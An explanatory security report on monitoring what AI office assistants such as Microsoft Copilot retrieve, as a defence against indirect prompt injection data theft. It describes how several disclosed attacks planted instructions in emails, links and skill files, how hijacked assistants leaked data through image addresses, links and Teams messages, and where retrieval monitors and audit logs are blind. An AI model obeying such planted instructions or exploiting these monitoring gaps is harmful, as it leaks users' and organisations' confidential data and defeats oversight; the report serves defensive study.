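# Monitoring What AI Agents Retrieve to Detect Data Theft by Prompt Injection

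## What is the attack, and what would a monitor watch?

An AI office assistant can search an organisation's email, chats and files on behalf of the employee who uses it. An outsider can exploit this access to steal data by putting instructions in an email, a shared document or a web page for the assistant to read. If the assistant follows them, it retrieves confidential material and sends it outside the organisation. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

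Some defences scan incoming text for planted instructions, and others block the routes by which data could leave. Retrieval monitoring covers the step in between, when the AI assistant retrieves documents, or parts of them, into the text it works from. The monitor tracks which documents the assistant retrieves and raises an alarm when one does not fit the user, the task or past behaviour. It gives most weight to retrievals that cross a classification boundary, such as fetching a file marked Secret to answer a question about the canteen.

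Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well this exact defence works. Any estimate has to rely on evidence from related systems that monitor how human staff open documents or detect hijacked AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools such as search, file access and email.

### One request, start to finish

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, is a convenient example because Microsoft documents it in detail. Suppose an employee asks, "What did we agree with the Leeds supplier about delivery?" According to Microsoft, Copilot first searches the organisation's data for relevant emails, chats and documents, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It then adds what it finds to the question, sends the enlarged prompt to the language model, and returns the model's answer to the employee.

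According to Microsoft, the search index matches by meaning as well as by exact words, so a question about delivery could return a file that mentions only lead times. This general design is called retrieval-augmented generation. It exists because a language model learns from broad text that does not include the firm's own papers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that inserting those papers into the prompt lets the model answer from them.

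A search engine chooses the documents based on the employee's loosely worded question, so some of them will be irrelevant even when there is no attack. A monitor therefore has to treat some odd retrievals as normal.

Newer products can take actions as well as answer questions. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent for multi-step office tasks, lists sending email, posting in Teams, scheduling meetings, managing files and searching across the enterprise. Cowork breaks a request into steps and carries them out in turn, so one request can trigger several searches that the employee may not have foreseen. Before a sensitive action such as sending an email, Cowork shows a preview and asks for approval, but the user can waive further prompts for that kind of action for the rest of the conversation. In this report, a session is everything an agent does in response to one user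 request.

Copilot can open only the files that the employee herself has permission to open. This restriction helps against a nosy colleague, but it does very little against planted instructions.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Until then, people had mostly worried about users who typed hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with no access to the chatbot can inject prompts by placing text where the system is likely to retrieve it, because retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions.

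Microsoft (2025) explains that the application joins outside text to the user's instruction and gives the model both as one input. The model may then follow anything in the outside text that reads like an order. The attacker can hide the order from people with white text on a white background or non-printing characters, but a visible order in a plain text file can also work. The text can arrive in an email, a shared document or the output of any tool that the assistant calls.

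Programmers have largely fixed a similar weakness in older software called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. The fix is to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database cannot mistake one for the other. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and the model may well approve a candidate for interview because he hid a line in his CV telling it to.

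Developers can train models to give less weight to instructions inside data, or mark the data so that it stands out. David C grants that these measures make attacks harder but doubts that they will ever remove the problem. Microsoft still warns on its support page for the personal version of Cowork that the assistant may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions".

Once the model starts following the injected instructions, the assistant first finds or summarises the data the attacker wants, then sends it through an outbound channel, which is any route by which data can leave the organisation. Microsoft's article describes several channels: an image whose web address contains the stolen text, so that the user's browser sends the text just by loading the image; a link that the user has to click; and a tool that writes to a public place. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, the software developer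 Willison attributes the danger to a combination of three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to get data out. An office assistant that reads internal files and outside email has the first two by design.

### Why the permission check passes

In computer security, a program that misuses its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

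Every check in that story worked as designed. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using for which purpose.

The assistant's case differs because it holds one authority, the employee's, but takes instructions from both the employee and whoever wrote the text it has just read. The attacker in Reddy and Gujral's threat model has no account in the organisation and cannot put a question to the assistant, but can send an email. When instructions planted in that email lead the assistant to request a file, the request goes out under the employee's name. The permission system checks only whether she may read the file, and because she may, it allows the request. Her permissions also cover far more than any single task requires, so the attacker has many files to choose from.

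Hardy's remedy was to tie each piece of authority to the request it was meant for. This is hard to do with a language model when the user's words and the attacker's words are mixed in a single prompt. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit the damage it can do when confused.

So the permission system can establish who is requesting a document, but not why. A retrieval monitor uses the circumstances of the request to guess the reason.

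### Where the monitor would sit, and one line of its log

An inline monitor would sit between the search and the model, and could hold back a suspicious document before the model received it. A monitor could instead read the log afterwards and alert an analyst, but the data may already be gone by then. Suitable logs already exist. According to Microsoft, each Copilot interaction enters an organisation-wide audit log and then, if the customer has connected the two, a table that the security team can search with its usual tools.

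The documentation that Microsoft publishes for these audit records shows what such a monitor would have to work with. A record gives the user, the time, the application in which the exchange took place and, where one was involved, the identity of the agent. It also lists every resource that the assistant touched. Below is an abridged record in that format, with invented values, for an employee who has asked for a summary of the morning's email:

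```
"AppHost": "Outlook",
"AccessedResources": [
  {"Action": "Read", "Type": "Email",
   "Name": "Updated delivery terms",
   "Status": "Success", "XPIADetected": false},
  {"Action": "Read", "Type": "docx",
   "Name": "Acquisition plan.docx",
   "SensitivityLabelId": "3b7e...",
   "Status": "Success", "XPIADetected": false}
]
```

The sensitivity label shows how confidential a document is, and the log stores it as an identifier that the monitor must look up. The last field records whether Microsoft's own filter detected an injection in that item (XPIA is Microsoft's abbreviation for a cross-prompt injection attack). The field is "false" both for a clean email and for a malicious one that the filter missed.

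The second entry looks normal on its own. The same line would appear if the employee had asked for the acquisition plan, or if the email had mentioned the acquisition and the search had returned the plan as background. It is suspicious here because it follows a request for a summary of the mail and an email from outside, and the request did not call for a highly classified file. A monitor therefore has to judge each retrieval in the context of its session.

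*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two main ways to detect intrusions. Signature detection looks for patterns defined in advance as bad. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect, so it may catch attacks nobody has seen before, but a patient attacker can gradually train the system to accept bad behaviour as normal. Retrieval monitoring is mostly anomaly detection, perhaps with a few fixed rules about labels. It fits David C's advice to log tool use and to know what normal operation looks like.

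A monitor that watches what an agent retrieves would miss the theft of data already in the agent's working text, because the attack needs no extra retrieval and the list of retrieved documents looks normal. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) built a fictitious banking agent and planted instructions to email out personal data that the agent had already seen while doing its proper task. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time on average on AI models released between 2023 and early 2025. That rate is out of date, but the attack's design is still relevant.

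### Four rates and a formula

Four quantities describe how well any such monitor works. The detection rate is the share of real attacks that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks, and it depends on the world rather than on the monitor. Precision, the quantity that an analyst feels, is the share of alerts that turn out to be real attacks. The other three determine it:

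$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are attacks and set off an alert. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and set one off.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 sessions, attackers have hijacked 100, meaning that the agent acts on injected instructions in those sessions. The monitor catches 90% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

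| | Hijacked | Harmless | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The monitor classifies 99% of all sessions correctly, but only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are true, a precision of about 8%. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, applied to a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick people that false positives far outnumber true ones.

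The formula also shows that when attacks are rare, a designer can raise precision much more by reducing false positives than by catching more attacks. If the monitor in the table caught every hijacked session instead of 90% of them, precision would rise only to about 9%. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged one harmless session in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, precision would rise to 47%.

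A false-positive rate can be measured per retrieval or per session, and a rate of 1% can describe very different monitors depending on which is used. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless retrievals, and a harmless session contains eight, the chance of at least one false flag in that session is 1 − 0.99⁸, or nearly 8%, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a strange question tends to bring back several strange documents at once, and that would lower the chance.

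### An invented firm

Rates are easier to judge when converted into numbers of alerts. Suppose a firm has 10,000 staff who each start 20 assistant sessions a day, and the assistant retrieves eight documents per session. The firm then has 200,000 sessions and 1.6 million retrievals a day. These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured at a real company.

At this firm, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would produce about 2,000 false alerts a day. In the table, one session in every thousand is hijacked, which would mean 200 successful hijackings a day. A firm with that many would surely have switched the assistant off, so a realistic base rate must be far lower, and the monitor's precision would be lower too.

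## What does a hijacked assistant retrieve?

No organisation appears to have published the retrieval log of a real hijacked session. The closest evidence comes from security researchers who hijacked Microsoft's assistants as demonstrations and described how they did it. Five such findings became public between June 2025 and December 2026. The researchers wrote mostly about how the data got out and less about the emails and files the assistant opened, which are what a retrieval monitor would record. The log entries discussed here are therefore inferences from the researchers' accounts.

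The attacks differ in what the assistant fetches. In a broad sweep, it gathers many files at once. In a targeted fetch, it retrieves a particular email or document that the user's request did not require. In a no-fetch leak, it retrieves nothing extra and sends out material it had already fetched to answer the user.

### Five disclosed attacks

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes an attack that his team at the firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. "Zero-click" means that an outsider could steal a victim's data by sending her one email, without her clicking on anything. The data-security firm Varonis found two attacks that require the victim to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. *Reprompt* concerns Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and *SearchLeak* (2026) concerns the search tool in the version that companies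 buy. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the AI risk-assessment company PromptArmor, reports a theft of files through Copilot Cowork. ReLeak is the work of the EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* summarises Cato's report of 3 December 2026.

| Attack | Product | Data in reach | Pattern | Known real use | Fixed |
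|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Chat history and whatever Copilot had already fetched | No-fetch leak | None | May 2025 |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | Copilot Personal | Name, location, remembered details, last conversation | Unclear | None | January 2026 |
| Cowork attack, May 2026 | Copilot Cowork | Nearly any file the user could open | Broad sweep | Not discussed | No fix reported |
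| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Copilot Enterprise Search | Email, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Targeted fetch | None | By mid-June 2026 |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email, documents and financial data open to the user | Unclear | None | September to November 2026 |

Microsoft took weeks or months to close these holes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May. Reprompt took about as long to fix. According to Harper's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*, Varonis warned Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and the patch came on 13 January 2026. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Cato disclosed its three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and that the patches followed between 17 September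 and 15 November. Until a patch arrives, the maker's filters do not stop the attack, so a customer would want a second defence. The Cowork attack, which Willison (2026) covered on 26 May in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, may still be unpatched. PromptArmor treats it as a risk of the product's design rather than a bug, mentions no fix, and points administrators to settings that restrict file downloads.

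The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody used these attacks. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Microsoft runs the servers, so it could look for traces that customers cannot see. The evidence for the other attacks is weaker. Cato was "not aware" of affected customers, and ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, said in its notice *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* that nobody had reported active exploitation of SearchLeak. Because a company cannot report a theft it could not see, these cases give no usable estimate of the base rate.

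### EchoLeak: the log shows a normal search

Suppose an employee asks Copilot how much parental leave she can take. Copilot's search returns the staff handbook, two old emails about leave and the attacker's email. Ravia's team wrote that email to touch on many everyday office topics, so that different questions would bring it up. Copilot reads the email and follows the planted instructions. It picks the most sensitive item in its working text and puts it into a web address, which the employee's browser sends out while loading an image.

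Copilot did not run a second search. The attack could reach the chat history, anything Copilot had already fetched from her mailbox, files and Teams chats, and preloaded details such as her name. The log for this session would list four items, all retrieved in response to her question.

The attacker can also reach material already in the chat history. If the employee asked about planned redundancies an hour before the attack, that material is still available, but its retrieval was logged in an earlier session in which nothing went wrong. A monitor that checks one session at a time would not connect that retrieval to the attack.

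The attacker's own email is the only trace. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever an outside email appears beside a confidential file, but staff who deal with customers and suppliers produce that combination all day. The email had also passed Microsoft's injection filter, so the detection field in the log would have read "false". Ravia's team got Copilot to leave the email out of the references under its answer, so the employee would have had no sign of it. An investigator who knew what to look for could still find it afterwards in a log that lists everything the search returned.

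Ravia calls the underlying fault a scope violation, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. In his view, an email from outside the organisation should not be able to relate to internal data. A retrieval log can show that the email and the internal data were present in the same session, but not that the email caused the model to use the data.

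### Why a better detector does not help

In a no-fetch leak, the user's question determines which documents are retrieved before the model acts on the planted instructions. The list of retrieved documents is therefore the same as in a harmless session with the same question, except that it includes the attacker's message.

Any retrieval monitor, however sophisticated, is a rule that takes the list, along with the user, the task and past behaviour, and decides whether to raise an alarm. If all of these look the same in hijacked and harmless sessions, the rule must treat both alike:

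$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no-fetch leak}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{harmless session})$$

The left side is the detection rate for these thefts, and the right side is the false-positive rate. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions will therefore catch about 1% of no-fetch leaks. A more sensitive setting raises both rates. More training data or finer sensitivity labels would not make the two rates differ, because neither adds information about what happened after the retrieval. Detecting this kind of theft requires monitoring something else, such as what the assistant sends out.

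The equation is based on the assumption that hijacked sessions are a representative sample of all sessions. In practice, a thief gains most from sessions that contain confidential files, and a monitor may flag those somewhat more often than others. But this difference is small in the cases that matter most. If an employee has a good reason to open the acquisition plan, a well-made monitor won't flag the session, and a thief who hijacks it gets the plan.

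An attacker who stays invisible this way cannot choose what to steal. In the parental-leave example, he gets the staff handbook. To obtain a specific document, he must either wait for the employee to ask about it or make the assistant fetch it, which leaves an entry in the log. A retrieval monitor might therefore have some value even against attackers who know about it, because it would push them towards stealing documents they did not choose. No published experiment tests whether attackers would respond this way.

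### Copilot Cowork: a sweep inside a broad request

PromptArmor's attack started from a skill, a file of instructions that a user can add to teach Cowork how to do a kind of task. People upload skill files they find online, and the victim had uploaded one with an injection in five of its 81 lines. When she asked Cowork to review what she had worked on that week, it opened the skill, obtained a download link for each file it found, and put the links into a Teams message addressed to her. Cowork posted the message without asking for her approval, which PromptArmor found it does whenever the recipient is the user. When she opened the message, the links went to the attacker, and anyone who has such a link can download the file.

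This ought to be the easiest pattern to detect, except that a weekly recap calls for many files even without an attack. At the invented firm, where a session retrieves eight documents, a session that touched sixty would stand out by its count alone, but a harmless recap would also look through the documents the employee had edited since Monday. PromptArmor does not report which files Cowork opens for a recap without the injection, so nobody can say how many retrievals the injection added. If it added few, the attack comes close to a no-fetch leak, and the suspicious event is the creation of the download links, not the choice of files. The log may or may not record that event.

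An attacker who writes a skill also decides what kind of request will trigger it, so he can pick a task that makes a sweep look normal. PromptArmor found that the injection worked whenever the model opened the skill, regardless of the exact wording of the user's request.

How much Cowork took depended on the model. With model selection set to automatic, it took recently edited files from the usual storage places. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 selected, it searched more thoroughly and also took every document that the user's earlier Cowork sessions had used that week. A more thorough model retrieves more when hijacked, which should make the attack easier for a monitor to detect. But it probably also retrieves more for harmless recaps, which would cancel that advantage.

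PromptArmor also points out that a weekly recap is the sort of job users schedule to run unattended. If the skill was malicious from the first week, a monitor that compares each session with past ones would find nothing unusual, because every later sweep would match the history it learned from.

### SearchLeak: the attacker writes the request

In SearchLeak, the employee clicks a link without asking Copilot for anything. The link puts text into Copilot's search box, and Copilot treats that text as her prompt. In Varonis' demonstration, Copilot then searched her mailbox and sent out an email's subject line, which contained a login code. An attacker could use such a code to get into another of her accounts.

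The retrieval log would show a mailbox search and at least one email that the employee never asked for, which makes SearchLeak the clearest targeted fetch among the five. But a monitor that compares retrievals with the request would probably miss it, because the logged request is the attacker's text and Copilot fetched an email as instructed. The request doesn't match what the employee wanted, but no log records what she wanted.

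The monitor could also check whether this employee normally searches her mail through Copilot, but if she does so every morning, her history is full of similar entries. Or it could examine the text of the request, which contained odd formatting and instructions that no employee would type. Varonis advises security teams to look for search links of that kind. This could work well here, but like an injection filter, it checks incoming text and does not use the retrieval.

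A monitor that concentrates on classification boundaries may also miss this case, because an automatic message containing a login code is unlikely to carry a sensitivity label, even though it is highly sensitive for a few minutes. Varonis says the same route could have reached salary information and acquisition plans. Fetching those might well have crossed a labelled boundary, but in the published walk-through the attack takes only the title of an email.

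### Reprompt and ReLeak: too little detail to tell

In Varonis' worked example, Reprompt takes the user's name, her location, the local time, what Copilot had learned about her and a summary of her last conversation, none of which is a document. The example resembles a no-fetch leak because the assistant already held the information, although the user had not asked for any of it. Varonis also suggests that an attacker could ask for a summary of all the files the user had opened that day. That would be a sweep or close to one, but the worked example does not include it. Reprompt affected only the consumer product, so an employer's audit log would normally contain no record of it.

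In Reprompt, after the first click, the attacker's server sent Copilot new instructions in stages, and each stage could depend on the previous answer. Varonis concludes that nobody can tell from the first prompt what the attacker is taking. Against a company's assistant, an attacker could use the same method to replace one large sweep with a series of small, unremarkable fetches. Retrieval logs would be useful here because they record what the assistant opened, regardless of where the instruction came from. Varonis advises makers of AI assistants to plan for the kind of risk a trusted insider poses and to use auditing and anomaly detection.

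Like EchoLeak, ReLeak starts with an email that the victim does not have to open. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, the attack begins when she asks Copilot to manage her inbox. Copilot then reads the planted instructions, which might tell it to collect email addresses or look for passwords in her mail. Infosecurity Magazine says more generally that Copilot could retrieve and leak information the victim had permission to see. Neither article says which items Copilot opened in the demonstrations, or how many.

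Which pattern the theft fits depends on the missing detail of where Copilot found the password. Managing an inbox already requires Copilot to read a lot of mail. If the password was in a message it had read for that task, the theft was a no-fetch leak. If Copilot also searched a SharePoint site, it was a targeted fetch, and the log would record a jump from mail to files that the request did not obviously need. TechRadar quotes Cato's researchers as finding that Copilot refused a direct order but obeyed one presented as a routine business requirement. Similar wording could also make an extra retrieval look like a normal step in the task.

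Some attacks don't even leave a malicious email in the log. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, another attack Varonis found in the consumer Copilot, in which a web page planted instructions in the assistant's permanent memory. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports a similar attack on ChatGPT. The malicious page appears in the log only once, when the assistant reads it. In a later session, the assistant could act on the remembered instructions without retrieving anything from outside, so a rule that looks for outside text next to confidential files would not match.

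### How often do no-fetch leaks succeed?

The banking study by Alizadeh and colleagues comes closest to measuring what a hijacked assistant retrieves. It uses AgentDojo, a simulated environment from 2024 for testing whether agents resist prompt injection. AgentDojo gives an agent a set of tools and a user's task, and plants an attacker's instructions in data the agent will read while doing the task. It then checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it carried out the attack. The full benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, set in an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank.

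In AgentDojo's existing tests of data theft, the stolen data came from a source the attacker controlled, such as an email containing a security code. Alizadeh and colleagues instead targeted data the agent had seen during the user's own task, as in a no-fetch leak. They combined each of the 16 banking tasks with four versions of an instruction to email personal data to a stranger. One version covered ordinary details such as the account balance and address, one covered only the password, and two covered the password along with other details.

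The attack succeeded about 20% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between those versions. When the attacker did not mention a password, the attack succeeded in 93% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama 4. When he asked only for the password, it failed every time against five of the six models. When he asked for both, models often sent the other details but not the password. Their caution seems to depend on how obviously secret an item is. A confidential memo looks much like any other memo, so models may guard it less well than a password, although the study did not test company documents.

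To compare types of task, Alizadeh and colleagues wrote 32 more, sorted all 48 into nine groups and ran them on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack succeeded most often when the user was looking up account information or managing a profile and login details. Tasks involving security alerts also ranked high, while payments and summaries of past transactions ranked lower. The researchers put the average success rate for most groups near 15%, but the overall rate in their results table is 11.4% for GPT-4o without added defences. They explain the ranking by arguing that an instruction to extract data blends in when the user's own task is to extract data.

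In this experiment, the attack worked best in the sessions where the retrieval log would look most normal. A request such as "show me all my accounts" requires the agent to fetch personal data, so the fetch is expected and doesn't trigger an alarm in a retrieval monitor.

The figures need care for two further reasons. The first is that the scoring code the researchers published for a broader version of the attack counts a single leaked item as a success, without checking whether the agent had already fetched that item for the user. Their reference solution looks up each item again. A request for a balance does not cause the agent to look up the customer's address, so an agent that emails out the address may have made an extra retrieval to get it. The success rates therefore combine leaks of data the agent had already fetched with leaks that involved an extra retrieval, and the study does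 not separate them.

The other reason is the age of the models, which run from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 4. There appears to be no published rerun of this test on 2026 models. PromptArmor's attack succeeded in all five trials against an agent built on newer models, which shows that people could still hijack one. But with so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as 48% at the 95% confidence level, and the result covers only one carefully prepared attack against one product.

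The share of real thefts that are no-fetch leaks depends on which attacks people choose to try. The study measures how often an attack works once someone tries it, so even an up-to-date success rate would not reveal that share. There is reason to expect a substantial share, because a no-fetch leak takes one step fewer than a targeted fetch and does not require the attacker to know which files exist. However, a thief who wants a particular document cannot rely on a no-fetch leak. The five disclosed attacks include one clear no-fetch leak, but researchers pick attacks that make a striking demonstration, so their choices are weak evidence of how common each pattern would be among criminals.

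This unknown share limits what any retrieval monitor can achieve. Let *s* be the share of attacks that are no-fetch leaks, *d* the detection rate for all other attacks and *f* the false-positive rate per session. The overall detection rate is then

$$D = (1 - s)\,d + s f$$

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the attacks that involve an extra retrieval and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. It also flags 1% of no-fetch leaks, since their retrievals look like those of harmless sessions. The monitor then catches 72% of all attacks if a fifth of them are no-fetch leaks, and 37% if three fifths are. Catching every attack that involves an extra retrieval would raise those figures only to 80% and 41%.

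## What counts as crossing a classification boundary, and do the logs show it?

When a hijacked assistant fetches an extra document, a monitor can catch the theft only if the log shows that the document did not belong in that session. Crossing a classification boundary seems the natural test, though people use that phrase for three different boundaries, and a retrieval can cross one without crossing the others.

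### Secrecy levels, company labels and outside text

Governments sort documents into levels, such as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret in the United States, and vet people before clearing them to read up to a given level. A cleared official also needs a reason to see a particular document, a requirement called need-to-know. Governments partly enforce this requirement by dividing the most sensitive subjects into compartments. An official with Top Secret clearance who works on submarines may not be allowed to read a Secret file about codebreaking.

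A company's sensitivity label resembles a secrecy level but is a weaker guide to who can read a file. Few companies vet staff for clearance to read "Highly Confidential" material, and the sharing settings of a file or its folder usually determine who can open it. The label may not restrict the assistant either. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, tells administrators to check what rights a label grants and whether any data-loss-prevention rule, which restricts what software may do with marked material, applies to Copilot. The label's name shows neither, and a file can be marked "Highly Confidential" without any Copilot rule applying to that label.

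The line between internal and outside text concerns trust, not secrecy. Neither a canteen menu nor a stranger's email is secret, but only the menu is trustworthy. EchoLeak crossed this line. Microsoft has started to let customers enforce it. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting, off by default, that keeps external or untrusted emails out of the material Copilot draws on for its answers. The setting covers emails, so a supplier's PDF that an employee saved to SharePoint would presumably still get through, as would the malicious skill file in PromptArmor's attack.

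Theft by prompt injection requires unreliable material to flow in and sensitive material to flow out to people who should not have it. Trust rules exist to stop the inflow, and secrecy rules exist to stop the outflow.

### No reading up, no writing down

The standard formal account of secrecy levels comes from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who developed it in the early 1970s at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, for the US Air Force. In their model every user, program and document has a label made of a level ℓ and a set of compartments *C*. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments:

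$$(\ell_1, C_1) \succeq (\ell_2, C_2) \iff \ell_1 \ge \ell_2 \ \text{ and } \ C_1 \supseteq C_2$$

The rule against reading up lets a user read a document only if her label dominates the document's label. The rule against writing down lets a program working with classified material write only to places whose label dominates the material's label.

Bell and LaPadula restricted writing even for cleared, trustworthy users because their software might not be trustworthy. A program with a hidden malicious function could use a user's clearance to read a Secret file and copy it somewhere public without the user's knowledge. A hijacked assistant is very similar to such a program.

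Suppose a naval engineer with Secret clearance asks an assistant to summarise her email. The assistant can reach both Secret files and outside email, which governments normally keep on separate networks. A message from a supplier contains planted instructions to find the report on the hull trials and email the results back. One way to apply the two rules is to give the session a classification level that rises to match the most highly classified text the assistant has read.

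| Step | Level of the text or destination | Verdict | Session level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the supplier's email | Unclassified | Allowed | Unclassified |
| Assistant retrieves the trials report | Secret | Allowed, because the engineer has Secret clearance | Secret |
| Assistant emails the supplier | Unclassified | Forbidden, because it writes down | Secret |

Retrieving the report breaks neither rule. It is dangerous because it puts Secret text into a session that can still email an unclassified address. Security researchers would like an alarm at this step, before anything has left, but the assistant may never send the email, so the monitor has to predict the destination from the task and the rest of the session. On this view, a retrieval crosses a boundary when it brings material into a session whose user, task or destination is at a lower level than the material.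 Here the engineer is at the right level, but the task (a mail summary) and the destination (an outside supplier) are not.

Waiting for the outgoing email gives better evidence, but not proof. If the engineer had asked for the trials report herself and then told the assistant to thank the supplier for a delivery, the thank-you note would break the rule too, because the rule compares levels and not what the email contains. Applied strictly, it would stop staff from writing to outsiders in any session that had accessed a classified file, and many of the alarms would be false.

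Unlike a list of retrieved documents, the rule against writing down covers no-fetch leaks, because it compares the destination with everything in the session, including what the user asked for. But the monitor needs access to the destination. In EchoLeak the destination was an image address, which a log of the assistant's tool calls would not have contained, so the monitor would have needed the text of the assistant's answer.

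Neither rule keeps the planted instructions out, since a user with Secret clearance may read unclassified mail. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, later reversed the rules to protect trustworthiness, so that a program that handles reliable data may not read unreliable data. An assistant that followed this rule could not open a customer's email.

### What the log needs to hold

An analyst would need eight pieces of information to reconstruct the engineer's session. The table compares them with the audit record that Microsoft documents for Copilot.

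| Needed | What it would show here | Copilot's documented record |
|---|---|---|
| User | The engineer has Secret clearance | Yes |
| Agent | An assistant opened the file for her | Yes, with the agent's name and version |
| Request | She asked only for a mail summary | The message's identifier, not its text |
| Document identifier | The file was the trials report | Yes |
| Label | The report is Secret | Yes, if the document has a label |
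| Source of each text | The instructions came from outside | Type and location only |
| Time | The report came after the email | Time of the exchange, not of each retrieval |
| Later tool calls | An email went to the supplier | Items created or changed, but no field for a recipient |

Microsoft's documentation covers only some of the properties in these records, so a real record may contain more than the table suggests.

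The missing request text matters most, because a monitor needs it to check whether a document fits the request. Microsoft says that administrators can view prompts and responses in a separate tool, activity explorer, and it offers an export service that returns the prompt, the response and the resources Copilot accessed. A monitor could use this data, but its builder would have to connect these sources first. Older Microsoft guidance directs investigators who want detailed interaction data to eDiscovery, a set of tools for collecting evidence in legal cases, which is better suited to investigating a theft afterward than to detecting one in progress.

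The origin of a text is harder to recover. The record gives an email's identifier, so a monitor could look up the sender and check whether the address is external. This check fails when a colleague forwards an outside email or someone saves an outside document in an internal folder, because the text then appears to come from inside. A flag in the record shows when Copilot used Bing to search the public web, but it does not identify the page Copilot read.

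A less obvious gap is that the logs may not show the order in which the assistant opened resources. One record typically covers a prompt and its response and lists all the resources together, and the documented entry for each resource has no timestamp. In the engineer's session, the record would show that the assistant had opened the supplier's email and the trials report, but not necessarily which it opened first. If it opened the report first, the email could not have caused it to fetch the report.

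Log coverage also varies between products. Microsoft describes logging the same basic information for Copilot Cowork as for Copilot. A list of files and labels would have captured only the first half of PromptArmor's attack, before Cowork created the download links.

Microsoft's log lists AI applications from other companies under separate record types. The customer must turn on pay-as-you-go billing to get many of these records, and Microsoft keeps them for 180 days. According to Microsoft's older guidance, auditing does not support Copilot interactions in Teams when transcripts are turned off, and Copilot's audit details leave out the identity of the user's device.

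### The user-query-document record

A monitor could do better with a purpose-made log. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that companies should expect some attacks on AI applications to succeed and should record enough to detect and investigate them. They propose what to log for each of fourteen kinds of threat. For retrieval, they propose a record that links the identifiers of the user, the query and the document. An application could then check whether the user is allowed to read each retrieved document.

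In their example, a junior developer asks about a project's financial risks and receives a restricted file about salaries, because the search never checked his permissions. The three-part record would expose that failure at once. It would expose a hijacking less easily, because the hijacked assistant requests documents that its user may read. For a hijacking, the useful comparison is between the query and the document, but it works only if the log records the user's request separately from the assistant's own search terms. In the engineer's session, a search for "hull trials results" after a request for a mail summary would be a strong clue. If the log kept only the search terms, the retrieval would look reasonable, because the document matches them.

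Zhang and colleagues also suggest recording where each document came from, who wrote it, how recently it changed and how high it ranked in the search results. They would measure the ratio of trusted to untrusted passages in the text given to the model, which would show when outside material arrives. For each passage, they would store a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. The fingerprint changes if the text does, which helps an investigator find out whether someone altered a document after it was indexed.

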